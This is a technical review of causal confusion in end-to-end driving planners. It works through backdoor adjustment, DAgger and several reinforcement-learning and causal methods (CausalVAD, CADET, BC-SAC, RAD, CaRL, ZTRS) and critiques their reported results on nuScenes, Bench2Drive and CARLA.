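Backdoor adjustment is a standard formula for separating the effect of one variable from that of a confounder, or common cause. In an invented example, 20% of frames are recorded near a junction. The car ahead brakes in 60% of those frames and in 10% of the others. The table shows how often the recorded driver brakes.

| | Car ahead brakes | Car ahead doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|
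| Near a junction | 70% | 50% |
| Elsewhere | 40% | 5% |

Of the frames where the car ahead brakes, 60% are near a junction. The driver brakes in 70% of those and 40% of the rest, which is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58% overall. When the car ahead doesn't brake, only 10% of frames are near a junction, and the driver brakes in 9.5% of all frames. Junctions account for part of this 48.5-point difference, because drivers slow down there anyway.

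The adjustment averages over junctions and other places in the same proportions in both cases:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here Y is the driver's braking, S is what the car ahead does and Z is the location. do(S = s) means setting S from outside instead of observing it. The driver brakes 46% of the time when the car ahead brakes and 14% when it doesn't, with junctions making up 20% of locations in both cases. The car ahead's own effect is therefore 32 percentage points, about two thirds of the apparent effect.

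The calculation is valid only if Z covers all the common causes and every combination of S and Z occurs in the data. If no car ever braked away from a junction, the cell with 40% would be empty and the average couldn't be calculated. Backdoor adjustment, like rebalancing, can't supply situations that are missing from the data.

A planner also shouldn't always use the adjusted figure. If it can detect the junction, the separate figures of 70% and 40% predict the driver's behavior better than the 46% average. Junctions are a good reason to slow down, so a method that removes their influence may discard information the planner needs.

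### What CausalVAD subtracts

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to VAD-tiny, a smaller version of the VAD planner, in *CausalVAD*. A driving context isn't a single recorded variable, so they need a substitute for Z. They run a trained VAD over the training set and collect its internal vectors for objects, map elements and moving road users. They cluster each kind of vector and keep the cluster centres (10, 3 and 6 respectively) as a fixed dictionary of contexts.

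Next, they train a new planner from scratch with extra modules. For each vector S, a module estimates the part C that the dictionary can reproduce and subtracts some of it:

S_clean = S − G ⊗ C

The entries of the gate G are learned numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊗ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A similar step corrects the scores the network uses to classify objects and map elements.

This subtraction approximates the formula under two assumptions. The first is that a feature is the sum of a causal part and a part due to context. The second is that averaging before the network computes its final probabilities gives nearly the same result as averaging the probabilities. Tang and colleagues call the method an approximation and don't claim to prove that it identifies causes.

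The derivation also has a gap. It expresses both the adjusted output and the output of an ordinary biased network as the causal part plus the average effect of context. If the two outputs were equal, the ordinary network would need no correction. The step makes more sense if the biased network averages over the contexts that usually accompany its input, as in the 58% above. But then the dictionary has to capture those contexts, and clusters of a biased network's features could equally capture what a typical car looks like. Tang and colleagues chose ten object clusters partly because nuScenes has ten object classes.

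The gate also gets no separate training signal about which part is misleading. CausalVAD keeps VAD's original losses, so if a spurious cue lowers the error on the recordings, training favours keeping it.

| L2 error on nuScenes (m) | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Command to go straight | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Command to turn | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| All samples | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Speed halved | 3.80 | 2.84 |
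| Speed raised by half | 4.08 | 3.26 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.94 | 4.80 |

The gap in error between turns and straight driving shrank from 0.32 to 0.14 metres, which suggests that scenario imbalance affects the planner less. The evidence on ego status is weaker. False speeds increase CausalVAD's error, in metres, by about a fifth to a third less than they increase VAD-tiny's. But a speed of zero still multiplies CausalVAD's error by 8.9, compared with 9.4 for VAD-tiny. The paper describes the baseline as having no ego-status input, so the speed presumably enters indirectly through the overhead features, as Li and colleagues found in VAD.

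In another test, the researchers added noise to the planner's map vectors. At the highest noise level, VAD-tiny's error rose from 0.74 to 2.35 metres and CausalVAD's from 0.54 to 0.86. They take CausalVAD's stability as proof that it cuts spurious links. But a planner that ignored the map would be just as stable, so the result doesn't show whether CausalVAD resists bad cues or fails to use good ones.

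On Bench2Drive, CausalVAD raised the driving score from 42.73 to 49.83 and the success rate from 14.2% to 19.4%. AdaptiveAD, an earlier planner by some of the same researchers, reached almost the same driving score by separating scene and motion into two branches, without any causal formula. Replacing CausalVAD's dictionary with random vectors would show whether the gain comes from the contexts it stores or just from the extra modules.

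### Changing what the planner imitates

Huang and colleagues locate part of the problem in the training target. A human's path includes drift, habits and steering errors that nothing in the scene explains, so a network can fit them only by using irrelevant details. Their perception-guided self-supervision (2025) adds three training signals, which it computes from the planner's own detections of lanes and road users:

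- The planner has to choose the lane in which the expert's path ends: the current one or one of its neighbours.
- The target path moves onto the centre line of that lane wherever the expert drove close enough to it.
- The planner pays a penalty when its path overlaps the predicted position of another road user.

The resulting planner has a driving score of 78.08 on Bench2Drive and completes 48.6% of routes successfully, compared with 42.35 and 15.0% for VAD. The researchers also changed how far ahead the controller aims at higher speeds, which may explain part of the difference. Their comparison of training methods on merging and overtaking routes is more informative.

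| Training | L2 error (m) | Merging success (%) | Overtaking success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Centre-line target added | 0.78 | 24.4 | 26.3 |
| Lane choice added | 0.75 | 23.8 | 44.4 |
| Collision penalty added | 0.77 | 35.0 | 73.3 |
| All three signals, no imitation loss | 2.89 | 31.3 | 35.6 |

The collision penalty improved overtaking the most, while the L2 error rose slightly. A planner can't reliably reduce this penalty without taking account of other vehicles, so the result is some evidence that the trained planner does so. But the researchers didn't edit scenes to test which cues change the plan.

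Some of the gain comes from rebalancing. The weights for the lane choice are 1.07 for the current lane, 32.5 for the left lane and 26.5 for the right, which implies that the expert stayed in its lane in about 93% of samples. These weights raised the share of moves to the left lane that the planner recognised from 63% to 73%. The share reached 88% when the researchers judged the expert's lane from two seconds of driving instead of three.

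The method mainly improves the behaviors its signals cover. The planner succeeded on 73% of overtaking routes but on only 44% of routes that test traffic signs, where several competitors did better. It also hit the open door of a parked car and failed to yield to an emergency vehicle behind it, because its detector had no separate category for either. The new target shifts the expert's path sideways but roughly preserves its timing, so the planner can still learn to copy its own current speed.

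### Can recordings identify a cause?

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training statistics can't separate a true cause from a misleading cue if the cue accompanies the expert's action in every environment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames contain a hazard, and the driver brakes in exactly those 100. If a mailbox stands beside the road in the same 100 frames, "brake for hazards" and "brake for mailboxes" fit every frame equally well. Sorting the frames by weather doesn't separate the two rules. The argument is correct in this case, and it applies to any method that relies only on the recordings.

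The argument is too strong when a link is stable but imperfect. Suppose the mailbox appears in 90 of the 100 frames with a hazard and in 90 of the 900 without one, in the same proportions in sun and rain. The driver then brakes in half of the frames with a mailbox, whatever the weather. A test that checks only whether this link is stable would wrongly accept the mailbox as a cause. But 90 frames show a mailbox and no braking, so a network that can also detect the hazard has the data to learn that the mailbox doesn't improve its prediction of braking. If the network often misses the hazard, the mailbox still helps it predict braking, and training may favour that cue.

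CADET brings in outside information in the form of simple physics. It takes a finished planner and removes one detected road user at a time, measuring how much the plan changes. Dividing by the largest change in the frame gives the influence I. It also calculates a plausibility ρ between 0 and 1 from the road user's class, the detector's confidence, and whether the road user is in the vehicle's path or on course to hit it. Ignoring an optional term for variation between environments, the score is

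I × (1 − ρ)

CADET flags a road user when the score exceeds 0.5 and ρ is below 0.6. It can then remove the flagged road users and plan again without retraining.

To test the method, Guo and colleagues wrote a simple planner that brakes for real hazards but also for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, billboards. In the table, precision is the share of a rule's flagged objects that the planner wrongly relied on, and recall is the share of all such objects that the rule flagged.

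| Rule for flagging objects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Influence varies with environment | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The results show that influence and physics work much better together than separately. The experiment doesn't test the general claim about training statistics, because it has no expert recordings to compare the planner with. It also suits CADET, since the planted cues are mostly roadside objects that CADET's physics rule classifies as irrelevant.

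Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a real camera-based planner, on 81 nuScenes frames. Removing a physically relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6% on average, over nine times as much as removing an irrelevant one. Removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed it by 4.8%, which they present as a sign of occasional severe confusion. But this result compares the largest of about 40 values per frame with an average, and the largest of many small values can be high by chance. They also divide by the frame's largest change, which adds to the problem because some road user gets an influence of 1 even when none matters much.

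Removing the flagged road users raised SparseDrive's L2 error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that L2 error doesn't measure whether a planner uses the right cues. They may be right, but the error would also have risen if the flagged road users had been harmless or even useful. Their stability measure rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, and on real frames they select its test objects with the same physics rule that CADET uses to choose which objects to remove. They show that this kind of overlap inflates the measure. A closed-loop test would show whether the planner drives better without the flagged road users.

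The physics rule can also miss relevant road users. It gives almost no plausibility to anything behind the vehicle or off to the side, including an approaching ambulance. A school bus stopped on the other side of the road is also outside the vehicle's path, yet US drivers must often stop for it. CADET could therefore flag a planner's correct response to either. It would also miss copycat behaviour, because it audits only the planner's reliance on other road users, not on the ego status.

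## Does letting the planner practise remove the shortcuts?

A planner that repeats its last action looks competent when tested on someone else's driving, but when it drives, it never starts moving from a stop. Each second it spends stopped at a green light is an example of repeating the last action being wrong. Adding these examples to the training data should stop the last action from predicting the right one.

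In the earlier 600-frame recording, with its six switches between driving and standing still, copying was wrong on 6 frames and the 97%-accurate visual rule on 18. A copying planner that drives the same route from a standstill is wrong on about 300 frames. Adding that drive to the training data, with an expert's labels, brings the totals to about 306 errors for copying and 36 for the visual rule. Another 600 frames of the expert's own driving would have left copying more accurate than the visual rule.

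A network that can combine the two signals needs a second round of practice. After the first, it has about 300 examples of a stationary vehicle that should move off, so it learns to follow the light when stationary. But it has only three examples of a moving vehicle that should stop, against about nine frames in which a moving vehicle misreads the light, so it learns to ignore the light when moving. On its next drive it sets off and never stops, which adds about 300 examples of a moving vehicle that should stop. Following the light then becomes the best rule whether the vehicle is stationary or moving.

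### Asking the expert about the planner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this procedure into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and a network trains on the recording.
2. The network drives. In some versions the expert takes over at random moments, less often in each round.
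3. The expert gives the right action for every situation that came up.
4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new network on the whole set.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program keeps the network that does best in validation.

Let J be the total cost of a drive with T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The guarantees for behaviour cloning and for DAgger are

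J(cloned) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J(DAgger) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + c

Here ε is the cloned planner's error rate in situations the expert reached, and ε_N is the lowest average error that a single network could have had over the situations from all N rounds. The most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the drive, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, is u. The constant c doesn't grow with T, and N has to grow roughly in proportion to uT.

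In the 600-frame example, copying has an error rate of 0.01, and the first bound is 3,600 errors. If the visual rule is the best available, ε_N is 0.03. If the cost counts only disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the second bound is 18 errors plus the constant. The error rate is three times as high, but the guarantee is much stronger because it covers the situations that the planner's own driving leads to.

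The second bound depends on an expert who can recover from the planner's mistakes. If one wrong action makes a crash unavoidable, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's. The proof also assumes unlimited practice drives in each round and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have. For a modern planner, the proof therefore supports using DAgger but doesn't guarantee the result.

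The expert also has to be available throughout training to give the correct action in situations the planner's own driving led to. A human would have to give the right steering angle while a half-trained network steers the car, which is difficult and, on a real road, dangerous. A rule-based expert in a simulator can do this easily, but DAgger copies that expert's faults into the new examples too. The original PDM-Lite, for instance, would still brake for pedestrians the planner's cameras can't see.

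Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, a racing game, a simple network steered from a tiny image of the track. Training on more of the human expert's laps did not improve its driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the network never fell off the track.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned network had no examples of being right against one and often got stuck there. The networks trained with DAgger eventually learned to free themselves. The inputs included the last six actions, so a network could have learned to simply repeat what it had just done. Practice evidently helped even with those inputs available, but the experiment doesn't show how much the networks still relied on them.

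### Adding a penalty for crashes

In reinforcement learning, the planner drives in a simulator without needing an expert's answers. It receives a reward, a number that depends on what happens, and training makes actions more likely if they led to higher rewards. A planner that brakes only when its own brake light is on would hit the car ahead and receive a lower reward, however well its rule fits the recordings.

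Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, make this argument explicitly. They expect planners that train in closed loop to be less vulnerable to spurious correlations, because such planners can learn how actions lead to outcomes. Their planner, BC-SAC, maximises

expected total reward + λ · 𝔼[log π(a | s)]

The second term is ordinary imitation, since it grows with the probability π that the planner gives to the expert's action a in situation s. The reward consists only of penalties, which begin when the vehicle comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge.

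The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate network rated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss. The table gives the percentage of simulated drives in which planners trained on the hardest tenth of segments collided or left the road. MGAIL also practises in the simulator, but it learns only to drive like the expert and gets no penalty for crashing.

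| Planner | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Distance covered, share of the human's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97 |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88 |

On the hardest 1% of scenes, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, the paper's headline figure, and 55% fewer than behaviour cloning. MGAIL achieved about half of that 55% reduction, so practice seems to help even without a reward, though scores varied by up to a point between training runs. On the unselected scenes, MGAIL did slightly better than BC-SAC.

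The choice of training scenes mattered too. Behaviour cloning failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes when trained on the full training set. When trained on only the hardest tenth, which had a sixteenth as many segments, it failed in 5.79%. But BC-SAC trained on the full set failed in only 3.72%, so its advantage doesn't come only from seeing more hard scenes.

BC-SAC covered 12% less distance than the human drivers, and a slower vehicle has fewer chances to hit something in ten seconds. The simulation replayed the recorded movements of other road users, so they couldn't brake for the vehicle. Lu and colleagues classified 40 BC-SAC failures, and 15 were collisions in which another road user ran into the vehicle because it wasn't where the human driver had been. MGAIL had 6 such collisions in 40 failures.

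### Practising in reconstructed streets

BC-SAC plans from a list of objects. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets a camera-based planner practise in real streets rebuilt with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and can quickly draw it from new viewpoints. One of its aims is to address causal confusion, including in planners that merely extrapolate their past motion.

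RAD first learns to detect lanes and road users, then imitates 2,000 hours of human driving, and finally practises in 3,968 reconstructed scenes of dense traffic. The drive ends with a penalty if RAD hits a moving road user or a fixed object, strays too far from the human's path, or points too far away from it. During practice, RAD alternates between reinforcement learning and imitation. The next table gives results on 337 other scenes.

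| Steps of reinforcement learning to imitation | Collision ratio | Mean distance from the human's path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.137 | 0.274 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.089 | 0.257 |
| 8 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.143 | 0.345 |

If each scene counts once, the best mixture reduced collisions from about 77 to 30. The threefold reduction claimed in the paper is relative to other imitation planners, the best of which had a ratio of 0.270.

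This gain depended on more than practice. Gao and colleagues also added training terms to correct specific mistakes. If the planner hits something ahead, one term shifts probability from all faster actions to all slower ones, and similar terms correct the steering. Without these terms, the planner had a collision ratio of 0.249, no better than imitation alone. It also gained nothing when the researchers kept the practice and the other penalties but removed all penalties for hitting moving road users, which gave a ratio of 0.238.

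RAD doesn't penalise the vehicle for failing to make progress. It measures deviation as the distance to the nearest point on the human's path, so a vehicle that stops on the path hasn't deviated. Imitation discourages standing still during training, but the published measures cover only collisions, deviation and smoothness, so they can't show whether RAD became safer partly by driving more slowly, as BC-SAC may have done.

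RAD's design also keeps the old shortcut easy to learn, because the network adds the vehicle's own state to its summary of the scene just before the last layers choose an action. Nguyen and colleagues partly blamed a similarly late input for TransFuser++'s tendency to steer straight at its target point.

### Learning from reward alone

RAD starts from imitation, and half of its penalties depend on the human's path. CaRL, which Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained without any demonstrations, tests whether reward is enough. It is a privileged planner with a small network that receives a simulator-drawn overhead picture of the road and traffic. At each step its reward is

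r = (share of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

When the planner commits an offence such as speeding, a penalty factor between 0 and 1 reduces its reward. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T, which is 1 point when the whole route is worth 100.

The researchers designed this reward after planners trained with a more complex one learned to wait at green lights. The older reward, from a planner called Roach, rewarded the vehicle at every step for matching a desired speed, position and heading. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary vehicle gets the full speed reward. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some planners learned to sit through the green phase and wait for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but at the end of training the planners still slowed down as they approached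 a green light.

These planners had never seen an expert wait. They learned to wait because of the reward, though to an onlooker the behaviour would look just like the inertia problem. CaRL's reward removes the incentive to wait because a waiting vehicle completes no more of its route.

With the simpler reward, the planner had less guidance and needed more practice. When each training update used 256 samples, its driving score on Longest6 v2 was 21, compared with 34 for a planner trained with Roach's reward. With 1,024 samples per update, the simpler reward's score rose to 38, while the score for Roach's reward fell to 2. After 300 million samples in total, CaRL reached 64, two points above a version of PlanT that the researchers had trained to imitate PDM-Lite. CaRL hit pedestrians about a seventh as often as PlanT, but it completed 82% of the route distance on average, compared with PlanT's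 96%.

On nuPlan, where the researchers trained a second version with 500 million samples, practice made a larger difference.

| Planner | Training | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | reward | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |

The two imitation planners lost 7 to 9 points when the other traffic began to react, and CaRL lost less than one. This fits the idea that practice helps a planner cope with departures from the recordings. But CaRL had practised in the simulator that scored it, and the hand-written planner still did slightly better. The CARLA version was trained on only seven types of scenario and tested in familiar towns, and nobody has tried either version in a real car.

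### Reward without driving

Most reinforcement learning changes two things at once: the planner trains on situations it has brought about, and a reward replaces the expert's action as the standard. ZTRS makes only the second change. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a camera-based network chooses among 16,384 fixed four-second trajectories. For each recorded moment, a program scores all of them with NAVSIM v2's formula. It subtracts 0.2 from any that would change the vehicle's motion too abruptly after the previous choice. Training then follows the gradient

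Σₐ Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

where π is the probability of choosing trajectory a in situation s, and Ψ is its reward, rescaled to average zero. Trajectories that score above average become more likely and the rest less likely. Because the program scores every option, the network doesn't have to find good ones by chance, which is why RAD needed to begin with imitation.

On NAVSIM v2's two-stage test, ZTRS scored 3.8 points higher with one vision network and 2.8 points higher with another than GTRS-Dense, a similar planner that, unlike ZTRS, learns from human trajectories. ZTRS trains on almost the same formula that scores the test, but this explains less of the gap than it might seem, because GTRS-Dense also learns to predict the parts of that formula. The gains are about as large as the 3.7 points that Löwens and colleagues once gained on this benchmark by leaving out a fifth of the training data.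 Li and colleagues also report leading results in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, which they take as evidence that ZTRS doesn't just exploit NAVSIM's scoring.

ZTRS can still use the recorded driver's speed as a cue. Where the driver had already begun to brake, trajectories that continue to slow will tend to score well. The planner's choices never affect its later inputs, so nothing breaks the link between the driver's braking and high scores for slowing.

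NAVSIM's formula may also do little to reward a planner for using information about traffic. Löwens and colleagues ran a planner without current images, and it did nearly as well on NAVSIM as its camera-based counterpart. It was trained partly on the components of a score like NAVSIM's.

Huang and colleagues added a collision penalty to training on recordings and found that it helped even without practice. Some of the improvement in RAD and BC-SAC may likewise come from penalising collisions, which imitation never does directly, rather than from practice.

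### Counterexamples that practice can't reach

Practice can supply a missing counterexample only if the planner's own actions can produce it, as is the case for several of PlanT 2.0's failures. For example, the planner treats an angled heading as a sign that the other lane is free. During practice, it would eventually turn outwards in front of oncoming traffic, and either an expert's answer or a collision penalty would correct it. It would also creep too close to a parked car that hasn't yet pulled out, another situation missing from the recordings.

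The swerve for traffic cones is different, because the planner's actions can't change which lane a construction site is in. If every site in the simulator blocks the planner's own lane, swerving whenever there are cones always earns full reward, so more practice would only reinforce the shortcut. The developers would have to add sites that require no swerve, as they would for imitation learning. These are predictions based on the design of the methods, since nobody has retrained PlanT 2.0 in this way.

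For practice to remove a shortcut, the shortcut also has to reduce the planner's reward. A planner that slows down at every junction, whatever the traffic, may lose very little reward, so training puts little pressure on it to replace that habit with attention to the other vehicles.

### Habits that suit the simulator

Practice can teach new shortcuts, because a simulator has regularities that real roads don't. In BC-SAC's and RAD's training, the vehicle behind repeats its recorded movement, so it will hit the planner's car if the planner slows down more than the human driver did. RAD's training hints also favour faster actions after a collision from behind. A planner could therefore learn to keep up with the recorded pace when it should brake, even though a real driver behind it would usually brake too.

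Reconstructed images are another possible source of shortcuts. RAD's scenes become noisy once the vehicle has strayed far from the recorded route, and pedestrians and dark streets are hard to render well. A network might use blur as a sign that the vehicle is off course. RAD limits the noisy images it trains on by ending the drive after a large deviation, but smaller deviations remain.

CARLA also has loopholes. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, it does not penalise a collision with another vehicle if the planner's vehicle is stationary. After a crash, a planner can wait until the scenario times out and the other vehicles vanish, or it can keep accelerating and sometimes push its way out to finish the route. An imitator would learn these tricks only by accident, but a planner that practises for the official score can be rewarded for them. CaRL's training ends the drive at the collision,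 so the planner gains nothing by waiting or pushing its way out.

### Fewer crashes or better cues?

The comparisons of BC-SAC, RAD, CaRL and ZTRS with imitation all use collisions, progress or benchmark scores. None of them tests what a planner does when a suspected cue changes but the right action stays the same, so none directly measures whether practice made the planner rely less on that cue. Fewer collisions could also come from slower driving, better recovery from small errors or larger safety margins. Researchers found the clearest shortcut in these papers, waiting at green lights, by watching what the planners did.

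RAD is the best candidate for a direct test, because Gao and colleagues have versions of the same network with and without practice. They could give both versions a false speed, or start both at the same speed behind a stopped vehicle, and compare how their actions change.

A high score on Longest6 v2 is weak evidence that a planner has no shortcuts. The imitation-trained PlanT 2.0 scores 74.7, well above CaRL's 64 and slightly above the 73 of the expert it imitates, but it still has the shortcuts for cones and heading. Those shortcuts cause crashes in CARLA's newer scenarios, which the Longest6 v2 routes leave out.
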